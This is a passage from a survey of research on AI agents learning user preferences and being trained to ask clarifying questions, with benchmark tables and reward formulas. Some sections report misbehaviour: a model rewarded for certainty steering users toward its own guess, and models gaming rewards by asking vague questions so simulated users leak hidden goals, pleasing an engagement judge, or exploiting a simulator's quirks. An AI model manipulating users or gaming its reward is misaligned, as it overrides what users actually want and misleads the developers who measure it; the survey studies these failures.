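4. It multiplies the improvements by the forecasts, adds them up and subtracts the cost.
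5. The agent asks about the preference with the highest net value for the effort, then recalculates. It stops when no question is worth its cost or it has used up its limit for that conversation.

In a test with 180 simulated users and ten tasks each, this agent scored 6.76 after penalties for effort and disclosure. An agent that valued each question only for its use in the current task scored 6.66, a difference too small to be sure of. An agent that never asked scored 6.29, and one that asked about everything scored 4.92. Asking about everything produced the best task results before penalties, so its low score depends on how heavily Wang and colleagues penalized effort and disclosure.

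The advantage of looking ahead was clearer over 20 tasks. Across that many tasks, 34% of the preferences worth the effort of asking about would not have justified a question in any single task. The agent that considered only the current task learned 5% of these preferences, while the new agent learned 80%. Among users who had such preferences, the new agent's lead grew to 0.26, which is statistically significant.

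Learning more of a user's preferences isn't always better, though. A program that knew every answer and every future task in advance asked about only 45% of them, and never needed to ask about one before the first task that used it. An agent can therefore wait until the user books a flight to ask about seats, as long as it considers later flights when deciding whether to ask.

### GATE

Knowing that an answer would be valuable doesn't tell the agent how to get an accurate one. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, studied this with real people. In their method, GATE (generative active task elicitation), a language model interviews a person and then uses the transcript to predict that person's judgements. GPT-4 conducted the interviews in one of three ways:

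- It asked open questions, for example about the person's hobbies and why they enjoy them.
- It asked yes/no questions, such as whether the person likes articles about health.
- It made up examples to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health.

The interviews lasted five minutes, and participants could answer in as much detail as they liked. GPT-4 wrote each question after reading the conversation so far, without calculating its information gain. (OPEN, described earlier, later added that step.)

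Participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted the probability that they would say yes to each. If it predicted 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers tracked this score minute by minute, so a method got credit for learning quickly.

Of the study's 388 participants, 183 judged which online articles they would read, 121 judged when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and 84 judged which strings of text look like email addresses. For comparison, 86 participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions, and 61 of those in the article test labelled existing articles.

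All three kinds of interview led to better predictions than GPT-4 made with no information about the person, although for email addresses only the made-up examples produced a statistically significant improvement. Yes/no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions on all three subjects, but the sample was too small to confirm this for the moral judgements. Open questions worked especially well for articles, where they were clearly better than having people label existing articles.

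Participants rated how mentally demanding their task was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found the interviews no harder than writing a description, and they tended to find yes/no questions and examples easier.

The study used GPT-4, which is now outdated, but it also shows that people can describe their own preferences badly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". An agent can catch such mistakes by testing a stated rule on an example. If a traveller says "always book the cheapest flight", the agent could ask whether they would leave at 5 a.m. to save €10.

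### Questions that shape the answer

GATE's participants also reported that the interviews raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This can help people work out what they want, but an interview may also partly create the preferences it is supposed to discover. For example, one open-ended question about stealing bread mentioned extreme hunger and poverty, which could encourage a participant to give those circumstances more weight.

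Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked for this by comparing the later judgements of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written descriptions. They found no overall shift. However, they compared the share of each group that said yes to each case, so they could have missed questions that pushed some people towards yes and others towards no.

Training can encourage a model to steer the user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a small model to teach simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each exchange, a second model estimated the probability of each type. The teacher earned a reward equal to the increase in the probability of the student's true type, u*:

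$$r_t = p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$$

A judge model compared its conversations with those of a teacher trained without this reward, and rated them better personalized 75% of the time but better in overall quality only 40% of the time. A version that used the logarithm of the probability won 74% of the time on personalization and 57.5% on quality, so personalization doesn't have to make conversations worse.

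Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher for certainty alone, whether or not its guess was right. This teacher pushed students towards hands-on activities, even after one student had said they preferred stories. A model can become more certain by learning what the user wants or by getting the user to go along with its guess.

A flight agent could make the same mistake by asking, "You'd rather save money, wouldn't you?" If nearly everyone says yes, the agent learns almost nothing from a yes. But an agent that doesn't realise the question is leading will treat each yes as evidence and store a preference the user may not have. Rewarding correct guesses avoids the problem in training, where the developer knows the simulated student's type. This is harder with real users, because nobody has the right answer to check the guess against.

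### ADAPT and Reflection-DPO

Interviewing a user in advance isn't practical for every chore. An agent making breakfast has to find out about the milk, the toppings and the order of serving as it works. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on this in a text simulation with eight breakfast tasks and 16 simulated users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or cereal poured before the milk, and between five and six apply to a typical task. Software checks whether the agent satisfied each one.

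The researchers also developed a training method, Reflection-DPO. It uses two copies of the same model, a "teacher" that can see the user's preferences and a "student" that can't. It works in five steps:

1. The student attempts a task, and at each step the teacher names the action it would take in the same situation.
2. If the two disagree, the student writes a question that might have helped it choose the teacher's action. For example, if the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, the student might ask about toppings.
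3. The software measures how useful the question is by how much it raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action:

$$\Delta_q = P(a_{\text{teacher}} \mid q, x) - P(a_{\text{teacher}} \mid x)$$

4. If the increase is large enough, the question becomes the right response for training. Otherwise the teacher's action does, unless the student considers it far less likely than its own. In that case the software discards the example. (If the student already gave the teacher's action the higher probability, the software uses that action without considering the question.)
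5. The student learns by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely and the student's original response less likely.

In step 3, x is the task history so far. Without this check, the student would tend to ask a question even when it had all the information it needed.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. The researchers trained it on 12 users, then tested it in new kitchens on those users and four others.

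| | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per task, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Ask before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, which knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

Both parts of the method mattered. Because the teacher never needs to ask questions, a student that copied its actions asked roughly one question per task and satisfied only 16.5% of new users' preferences. With ordinary training on the same chosen responses instead of DPO, the student satisfied 34.9%, about the same as with no training.

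Reflection-DPO did almost as well for new users as for familiar ones because the student learned how to ask rather than what particular people like. It therefore starts each breakfast with no information about the user's preferences. It asked nine or ten questions per breakfast and satisfied 14 percentage points more of a new user's preferences than an agent that never asked, which is less than one extra preference per breakfast. REVOIR later did better with about a fifth as many questions. An agent that remembered the answers could reuse them over many breakfasts, but Patel and colleagues leave that to future work.

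### When personalizing makes a reply worse

The ADAPT teacher was given every preference and still failed to satisfy a third of them, partly because it left out steps such as buttering the toast. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in conversation. It tested 21 models on questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday social reasoning. The simulated users differed in how they wanted answers explained, for instance in how much jargon or reassurance they liked. Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after asking the user questions, and with the user's full profile.

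For 61 of the 210 combinations of model and subject (29%), replies written after the model asked questions suited users less well than generic replies did, so asking questions doesn't guarantee a better reply. Some of these differences were tiny, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 29% figure is not a good estimate of how often current models fail.

The models could ask up to five questions but asked only about 1.5 on average. Models that asked more tended to give replies that suited users better. One answer may lead a model to change its reply without showing it which changes the user wants. But when the researchers made models ask a fixed number of questions, more questions led to better replies in social reasoning and worse ones in mathematics and science.

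Personalizing also made the models less accurate. They answered 65.2% of the questions correctly without any information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking. Most of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 points even when the models had the profile from the start. Having to ask lowered it by another 1.7. A model could avoid some of the loss by solving the problem first and adapting the explanation afterwards. That won't work if the preference affects the method, as when a student hasn't learned calculus.

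### Watching and listening

An agent can sometimes learn preferences without asking. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer a household habit from three recordings of a user's actions. The benchmark covers 290 preferences in simulated homes, shops and offices. The recordings show several habits at once, and the model must work out which one matters for a new instruction, such as "prepare an apple".

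The 2026 version of the paper includes newer models. GPT-5.5 received written logs of the user's actions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received video frames. The table shows how often each named the right preference.

| | With recordings | Without recordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, how to handle and store things | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5, order of tasks | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, how to handle and store things | 63.3% | 31.9% |
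| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order of tasks | 52.1% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 could guess most of the storage habits from common sense, but it needed data on the user's behaviour to learn the order in which the user does things. Models also planned better when they first wrote down the preference. With this step, GPT-5.5's plans needed an average of 7.5 corrections to match the right sequence of actions, compared with 14.0 when it planned directly from the logs and 5.0 when it was given the true preference.

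Xu and colleagues' results suggest when watching is better than asking and when it is worse, although they didn't compare the two. Watching is probably better for habits that people follow without thinking, if the agent already has clear records of them. Asking is better for a new user, or when several motives would explain the same behaviour, as with the traveller who chose flight A. The agent can also combine the two by writing down its guess and asking the user to confirm it. In practice, the agent would first have to find the relevant recordings, which the benchmark supplies.

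Users also reveal preferences in remarks that don't answer a question. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps a list of possible goals in plain language, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". For each goal, a language model plays a person who has it, and the software calculates how likely that person would be to say what the user said. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into a probability for each goal.

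The list of possible goals always includes an "unspecified goal", for which the model simulates a person with no stated goal. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", the unspecified goal may explain the remark better than cocoa or noodles. The system then treats its list as incomplete and proposes new goals. A flight agent could do the same when a user unexpectedly says "I'm bringing my dog", which would otherwise leave it without a usable estimate of what the user wants.

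Ma and colleagues tested the method on grocery shopping and household robot tasks with simulated users. Human raters preferred its results to those of a version that kept the list of goals but asked a model to pick the most likely one without calculating probabilities. However, the raters saw no significant improvement over a simpler system that read the whole conversation and acted on it. Using an answer the user has already given is better than asking for it, but an agent may not need an explicit list of goals to do so.

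### Keeping stored preferences up to date

An agent that remembers an answer may apply it too widely or for too long. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems with a user called Kate. She tells the agent that her favourite drink is Coke, so it brings her one when she is sleepy, but she prefers tea when she feels that way. After the agent learns this, her taste changes and she wants coffee. The agent doesn't ask either time, because its memory already contains an answer.

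Their system, PAHF, checks its memory before acting, asks the user when it finds nothing relevant, and updates the memory when the user corrects it. The researchers compared it with versions that could learn only from questions or only from corrections. Simulated users first taught the agents one set of preferences, then switched to another. After each round of learning, the agents did new tasks without feedback, so they had to rely on memory. The figures are success rates.

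| | Household, first preferences | Household, new preferences | Shopping, first preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that learned only from questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It was confident in its old notes, so it rarely asked again. In the shopping tasks, it still did much better than the agent with no memory.

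Adding questions to corrections improved the final success rate by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. The main benefit of questions came earlier, when they prevented mistakes with users the agent didn't know yet. Liang, Kruk and colleagues also show mathematically why an agent needs both. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of mistakes over T tasks is at most

$$K + \gamma\,T\,m^{-k}$$

where K is the number of times the user's preferences change, γ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous, and the agent asks k questions with m equally informative answers in each ambiguous task. Questions reduce the second term, but only corrections can keep the first one small. For example, with 100 tasks, 20% of them ambiguous, and two changes of preference, the formula gives about 8.7 with one three-way question per ambiguous task and 4.2 with two.

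The proof assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after every change, and the simulated users also corrected the agent reliably. A real user might drink the Coke without complaining. If a wrong choice would have serious consequences, the agent should occasionally check old preferences even when it has no reason to doubt them.

Several systems have rules to limit these errors. *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that puts the current request ahead of stored preferences, and stated preferences ahead of inferred ones. The agent stores an inferred preference only after consistent evidence from several conversations, and it can't automatically restore one that the user has rejected. The agent in *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) loads its memory at the start of each session and picks out the parts relevant to the current conversation.

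It is hard to decide how general a stored preference should be. The system in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) rejects guesses that are too specific or that conflict with the user's record, and it revises its guesses as new evidence arrives. In one example, after the user looked for a compact rental car in one session, it accepted the guess that they prefer "economical and simple options across domains". Such a guess lets the agent fill in details it has never seen the user choose, but someone who rents small cars may still want a good hotel. Li, Bose and colleagues give a similar example of a user who wants technical language when studying for an exam but plain language in a medical emergency. An agent should store the context along with the answer, for example "cheapest flight, for holidays".

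### Burden and privacy

Nobody knows how many questions of this kind people would tolerate over months of use. GATE measured the effort of real people, and so did Handa and colleagues' study of OPEN, but the interviews in both studies lasted only five minutes. The tests of ADAPT, PAHF and Wang's agent all used simulated users, who don't get tired or bored.

Each answer also gives the agent personal information. Wang and colleagues count this against asking a question, and give more weight to more sensitive details. Their simulated users refuse to answer some questions, and the agent remembers not to ask those again. A refused question still takes effort but carries no disclosure risk. Li, Tamkin and colleagues warn that even a small amount of information can sometimes predict much more about a person than they meant to reveal.

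Knowing the reason for a preference can help an agent make other decisions, but the reason may be private. Suppose a traveller needs refundable tickets because of hospital appointments. To book this flight, the agent only has to ask whether the ticket should be refundable. If it also asked why, it would know to avoid long journeys and nonrefundable hotels on later trips, but the user would have to disclose an illness. The agent could instead ask whether hotels should be refundable too, which would tell it some of what it needs for later trips without asking for the reason.

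## Training models to ask

Most of the agents described so far ask questions because a prompt or surrounding software makes them. A developer can also train the model itself to ask, but this takes special methods because the usual training seems to teach models to guess.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a request with two replies and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

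Language models often assume one reading of an unclear request instead of asking. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this happens because raters compare single replies without seeing the conversation that would follow. For example, if the request is "Book me a flight to Berlin on Friday," a rater who likes cheap flights may prefer "I've booked flight A, the cheapest" to "Is price what matters most?" The first reply looks finished, and the rater never sees the ticket the question would have led to. Combining raters' votes can make the problem worse, because the majority outvotes anyone who read the request differently.

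The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Zhang, Knox and Choi used a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies to choose between clarifying questions. Training on its choices helped one of three language models but made little difference to the other two. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study by Shaikh and colleagues in which RLHF was associated with fewer follow-up questions. Neither result shows how much of the guessing by today's commercial models has this cause.

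### Scoring the conversation that follows

The remedy is to judge a question by what happens after the user answers it. In the flight example, asking about price before booking is worth 0.84, while booking A immediately is worth 0.58. A rater who read both conversations up to the ticket purchase should therefore prefer the question, which reverses the training label.

Zhang and colleagues automated this for factual questions that have several correct answers, depending on what the person meant:

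1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each correct answer, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each question.
3. A second model reads each exchange and gives a final answer.
4. The score of a question is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer gets the share of users it satisfies.
5. The researchers use the scores to pick the preferred and rejected responses for DPO, the training method behind Reflection-DPO.

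By this measure, booking flight A satisfies 50% of users. Asking about price satisfies 80%, because everyone except the user who needs a refund gets the best flight. If asking and answering directly score the same, training favors the direct answer. An agent that had found flight D, which suits everyone, would therefore learn to book it without asking.

The table shows how well the final answers matched the expected ones (F1, out of 100) with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

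| | Requests with a question | Clear requests | Ambiguous requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 0% | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always ask, trained on examples only | 100% | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| The same, plus the single-reply reward model | 100% | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| The same, plus scores from the later conversation | 100% | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Ask or answer, with scores from the later conversation | 57% | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

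Scoring the later conversation taught the model to ask better questions. But asking also raised the score on clear requests by nearly 12 points, which is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarification helps models recover correct answers in general. Another likely reason is that the simulated user knew the answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained it word for word, but the remaining replies could still hint at it in ways a real user couldn't, since people ask factual questions when they don't know the answer.

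The model learned less about when to ask. A version built on Llama 2 agreed with human labelers 54% of the time on whether a request was ambiguous, compared with 52% for random choices.

### STaR-GATE

Andukuri and colleagues had tried a simpler method a few months earlier. It scores a conversation by how likely it makes a good answer, and needs no comparisons between replies:

1. GPT-4 invents 110 people and writes reference answers to everyday requests, each tailored to one person. This gives 25,500 combinations of person, request and answer.
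2. Mistral 7B, the model in training, asks a simulated user up to three questions. It holds ten such conversations for each combination.
3. Software keeps the conversation with the highest score, log P₀(g | t, s), where t is the request, s the conversation, g the reference answer and P₀ the probability under the original model.
4. The current model answers the request after reading the chosen conversation.
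5. The researchers train the original model on the chosen questions and these answers, then repeat the process with the result.

After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original model's on 72% of tasks. Step 4 was essential. A model trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. A model trained on GPT-4's reference answers learned to make up facts about the user, because those answers contained details the user had never mentioned.

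Most of the improvement behind the 72% win rate seems to have come from learning to use what the user said, rather than from asking much better questions. When the original model wrote answers based on the trained model's conversations instead of its own, its win rate rose to 57% at most, and the advantage was gone after the third round. STaR-GATE also fixed the length of each conversation in advance, so it couldn't teach the model when to stop asking.

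### Contrasting asking with answering

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, concentrated on the choice between asking and answering. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from conversations in which the right move at each turn is known:

1. The reply in the dataset becomes the preferred one. Gemini Ultra, a larger model, writes a rejected reply that makes the opposite move, for example answering where the original asks.
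2. During training, the model writes its own reply in the same situation.
3. If it makes the wrong move, its reply becomes the new rejected one.
4. If it makes the right move, a simulated user answers any questions until the model gives a final answer. If that answer is good enough, the whole exchange becomes the preferred response. Otherwise it becomes the rejected one.
5. DPO updates the model.

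Chen, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question asks for a company's total liabilities when the table covers two years. The figures below come from training on 50 conversations. The middle column shows the average of the F1 scores for asking and for answering, and the last column shows the score for final answers given after a clarifying question.

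| | Choosing whether to ask | Answers after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the human replies | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO on replies from a stronger and a weaker model | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| ACT without the model's own replies | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Contrasting asking with answering did most to teach the model when to ask, while the simulated conversations mainly taught it to use the user's reply. With 250 conversations, ordinary training scored nearly as well as ACT on choosing when to ask (86.9 against 89.6).

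On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, ACT barely learned when to ask. It chose correctly between asking and answering up to 88% of the time, but a model that never asked would have done about as well because few of the test questions were ambiguous. On the measure in the middle column, ACT scored between 51 and 53, compared with about 47 for a model that never asked.

### CollabLLM

Many requests have no single correct answer to check. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply by simulating what might come next, usually for two more turns, and averaging the scores of the resulting conversations. Each score is

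$$R = S - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\,1) + J$$

Here S measures how close the result is to the user's goal, the middle term is a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and J is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives for qualities such as engagement. The penalty discourages long conversations, but it is capped at 1, so asking more questions after that point doesn't increase it.

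The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of task. The results below are for the version that simulated new conversations throughout training.

| | Documents, similarity to the goal | Code, tests passed | Maths, correct answers | Documents, engagement mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

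The engagement score doubled, while the documents improved only a little. This would be expected if the model had learned partly to please a judge, though a more engaging assistant could also be a benefit in itself.

Of the groups here, only Wu and colleagues tested their trained model, CollabLLM, on real people. They had 201 participants write a document with the original model, the prompted one or CollabLLM. Those with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those with the original model. They also spent 15.6% less time than those with the prompted model, which one participant said asked "the same questions over and over". Because everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, the study doesn't show whether people would have preferred to get a quick draft and leave.

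### Rewarding information gain

If a long task fails, it is hard to tell whether a question was bad or the agent wasted a good answer. A reward for each question avoids this. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* measures how much an exchange raises the probability of the user's true intent:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(\theta^* \mid x,q,a) - \log P(\theta^* \mid x)\Big]$$

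Here θ* is the true intent (written as L tokens of text), x is the history, q is the question, and a is the reply. The reward is zero if the model doesn't ask a question.

In the Berlin flight example, a truthful answer to "Is price what matters most?" doubles the probability of the true intent, from 0.5 to 1, 0.3 to 0.6 or 0.2 to 0.4. If each intent is one token and logarithms are base 2, the reward is therefore 1 bit for every user, the same as the question's expected information gain. The reward is negative when an answer makes the true intent less likely. If the price-first user answers a vague question with "the earlier the better", the probability of the true intent falls from 0.5 to 0.24, and the reward is about −1.04 bits.

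In one of the paper's examples, a customer exchanges a pair of sneakers. Asking about the payment method scored 0.65 because the reply included a gift card number the agent needed. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange scored −0.05.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, as a separate "clarifier" that reads the agent's history after each action and decides whether to ask a question. During training, the clarifier writes several candidate questions at each point, a simulated user answers them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers trained it on 500 retail tasks from τ-Bench, a simulation of customer service, and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows success rates with Qwen3-8B, another small model, as the agent.

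| | Retail | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clarifier | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained clarifier | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's scores | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the first term of the formula only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| Complete request, no clarifier | 20% | 16% | 0 |

The drop in the number of questions is the clearest result. The retail gain is about two tasks, and each airline task accounts for two percentage points. Even when given the complete request, the agent failed at least 80% of the time, so better questions could not have helped it much. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%.

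The poor result for the first term alone is puzzling. All candidates in a group follow the same history, so the second term is the same for each and should cancel out when training compares them. The difference may come from how each version scored not asking, or from the small number of airline tasks.

The clarifier can also ask too late, because it runs only after the agent has acted. In one airline case, the agent upgraded a passenger's cabin before the clarifier asked whether the $600 limit covered the whole trip.

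*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that doesn't require the true intent. It rewards an exchange by how much the reply changes the probability of the agent's next action. A reply that misleads the agent would be rewarded as much as a helpful one, so InfoPO also rewards task success. The reward for changing the agent's next action gets the most weight when all attempts at a task score the same on task success, which then gives the model nothing to learn from.

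### A rubric for software questions

A developer can also write down what makes a question good. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) did this in *Asking What Matters* for coding agents that ask all their questions before starting. The reward comes from a language model that scores each set of questions in four stages, and a set that fails one stage gets no points for the later ones. They didn't use task success as the reward because they considered it too expensive to run a coding agent after every set of questions.

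| Stage | What earns a high score | The trick it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | The answer is not already in the request | Turning stated facts into questions that are certain to have answers |
| Diversity | The questions differ from each other and from those for other problems | Using one template for every problem |
| Answerability | The full problem description contains the answer | Asking about internal details that users can't see |
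| Relevance | The question concerns information that tends to decide success | Asking about whatever is most often missing |

The relevance weights come from an experiment in which the researchers removed different kinds of information from 700 problem descriptions. Error messages seemed to matter most, although the margins of error overlapped.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 3,000 examples and then on 1,000 problems with this reward, and called the result Clariti. The table gives the share of 250 problems that the same coding agent solved after getting answers to each model's questions.

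| | Solved | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Clariti without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Clariti without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete description | 41.6% | 0 |

Clariti leads GPT-5 by three problems, so the two are effectively tied, but Clariti asked about 40% fewer questions. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a current model might do better. Without the answerability stage, the result is hardly better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context and waste the user's time.

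### How each reward can go wrong

A model in training will find the cheapest way to earn its reward, whether or not this helps the user.

| Reward | What training needs | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | A reference answer | Keep asking, since any extra detail may make the reference answer more likely |
| Task success | A way to check the result | Get the simulated user to give away the solution |
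| Information gain | The true intent | Ask vague questions that make the simulated user disclose everything |
| Rubric or judge | Written criteria and a model to apply them | Write questions that look good but don't help |

The information-gain researchers saw the third of these tricks in early experiments. Their clarifier kept asking "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", and the cooperative simulated user revealed another piece of the hidden goal each time. They trained instead with a stricter simulated user that answers vague questions with "No, that's all" and discloses details only when a question asks for them.

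Models can easily game a rubric that rewards form. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which covers questions about pictures, adds 0.5 to the reward if the output ends with a question mark and has fewer than 50 words. A useless question can meet both conditions, so the paper also penalizes rephrasing the user's question and compares the output with a question written by a person. That comparison may give a low score to a good question that the person didn't think of.

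Any reward risks teaching the model to ask needless questions, and the obvious way to prevent this is to include clear requests in training and penalise questions about them. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) combines an information-gain reward with a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. The model loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request or failing to ask about an ambiguous one, and gets nothing for correctly answering a clear one straight away.

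Because answering a clear request earns no bonus, the scheme favours asking even for some requests that are probably clear. If the model assigns probability p to a request being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3(2p − 1) on average and answering earns −0.3p, so asking is better whenever p is above one third. If answering a clear request also earned 0.3, the cut-off would be one half.

On PACIFIC, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of the requests in that dataset are ambiguous, so about six in ten of its questions would be about clear requests. It was still far more selective than the same model with a ReAct prompt, which asked about 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones.

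Penalizing questions may also make a model stop asking too soon. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained a model on references that took up to three questions to resolve, and reduced the reward for each question. In one training run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. Other runs with the same method didn't have this problem, so developers should repeat training before trusting the result.

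Reflection-DPO, described earlier, uses another safeguard, keeping a question only if it makes the right action sufficiently more likely.

### New domains and new users

Some of the trained behaviour carries over to new subjects. The clarifier trained on retail tasks raised the average success rate of five agents on airline tasks from 24.5% to 29.9%. But both domains belong to the same benchmark and use the same kind of simulated customer. Clariti's test problems came from different software projects than its training data, but they were still software problems.

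CollabLLM's results suggest that a habit of asking transfers more easily than the judgment of when to ask. After training on coding, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Li, Wu and Meng say their method transfers across datasets, but they retrained the model for each one, so this shows only that the same settings work when the model is retrained on another dataset.

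Changing the user can affect performance as much as changing the subject. STaR-GATE's win rate fell from 72% to between 62% and 65% when different models played the user. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent's reward kept rising during training while its real competence fell, because it had adapted to the quirks of one simulated user. Making that user's replies more varied reduced the problem.

Using a bigger model to play the user isn't a reliable solution. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared agents trained with a smaller and a larger simulated user. At first, each agent did better with the simulated user it had trained with, but the order reversed after further training. The paper instead makes simulated users harder to understand by randomly replacing up to 40% of their sentences with "[inaudible]". The simulated user isn't told what the agent missed, so it is much like a real person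 who thinks they have been clear. Real people differ from simulated ones in other ways too, and *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) finds that even simulators trained to sound human fall well short of it.

### Training, prompting or computing at run time

Prompting is the cheapest option, and it probably works better than the experiments above suggest. Most of them used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are poor at following instructions about asking questions. Larger models did better even in 2024. With ten examples in its prompt, Gemini Pro 1.5 scored up to 85.7 for choosing when to ask on PACIFIC, between ACT's results with 50 and 250 training conversations. Gemini models also wrote more accurate database queries than the ACT model. For GPT-6 Astra, clearer instructions alone nearly eliminated mistakes on one set of paired tasks, as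 described earlier. A developer with access to a strong model should try a better prompt before training one.

An agent can compute the value of each question at run time even if the developer can't train its model. REVOIR, which works this way, did better on a cooking benchmark than a policy fine-tuned for it. Computing the value at run time also lets the developer change the penalty for asking at any time, for instance when the user is in a meeting. Training usually builds that penalty into the model, although Li and colleagues mention a 2025 system by Berant and colleagues that lets it be adjusted.

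Training is most attractive when an agent will handle many similar requests and must respond quickly. Li, Wu and Meng trained their model for about 22 hours on eight high-end processors, but it can now produce each question in a single response instead of through dozens of simulated exchanges.

A small trained clarifier can work alongside a much larger agent, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the agent. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the information-gain clarifier raised the success rate from 33.3% to 39.7%. An untrained clarifier more than four times as large reached 39.6%, but it asked 2.7 questions per task instead of 0.7.

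## Testing whether an agent asks well

To judge how well an agent asks, a tester needs to know whether it asks when it should, whether its questions affect the result, whether it uses the answers, and how much work the exchange makes for the user. Success rates alone would not have revealed the difference between the trained and untrained clarifiers, nor would a count of questions have shown whether the answers helped.

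### Why one score misleads

Suppose half the tasks in a test need a question, as in Matsnev's. An agent that asks about every task gets an F1 score of 0.67, which looks respectable even though the agent doesn't need to read the requests to get it.

The table compares the selective agent with three others. The selective agent asks about 40 of the 50 unclear tasks and five of the 50 clear ones. Each unclear task is paired with a clear one, and "Pairs right" counts the pairs in which the agent asks about the unclear task and acts on the clear one. The last two columns show the average value of the result minus the penalty for asking. These averages are based on the assumptions that a right result is worth 1, that an answer always leads to a right result, and that a guess on an unclear task is always wrong.

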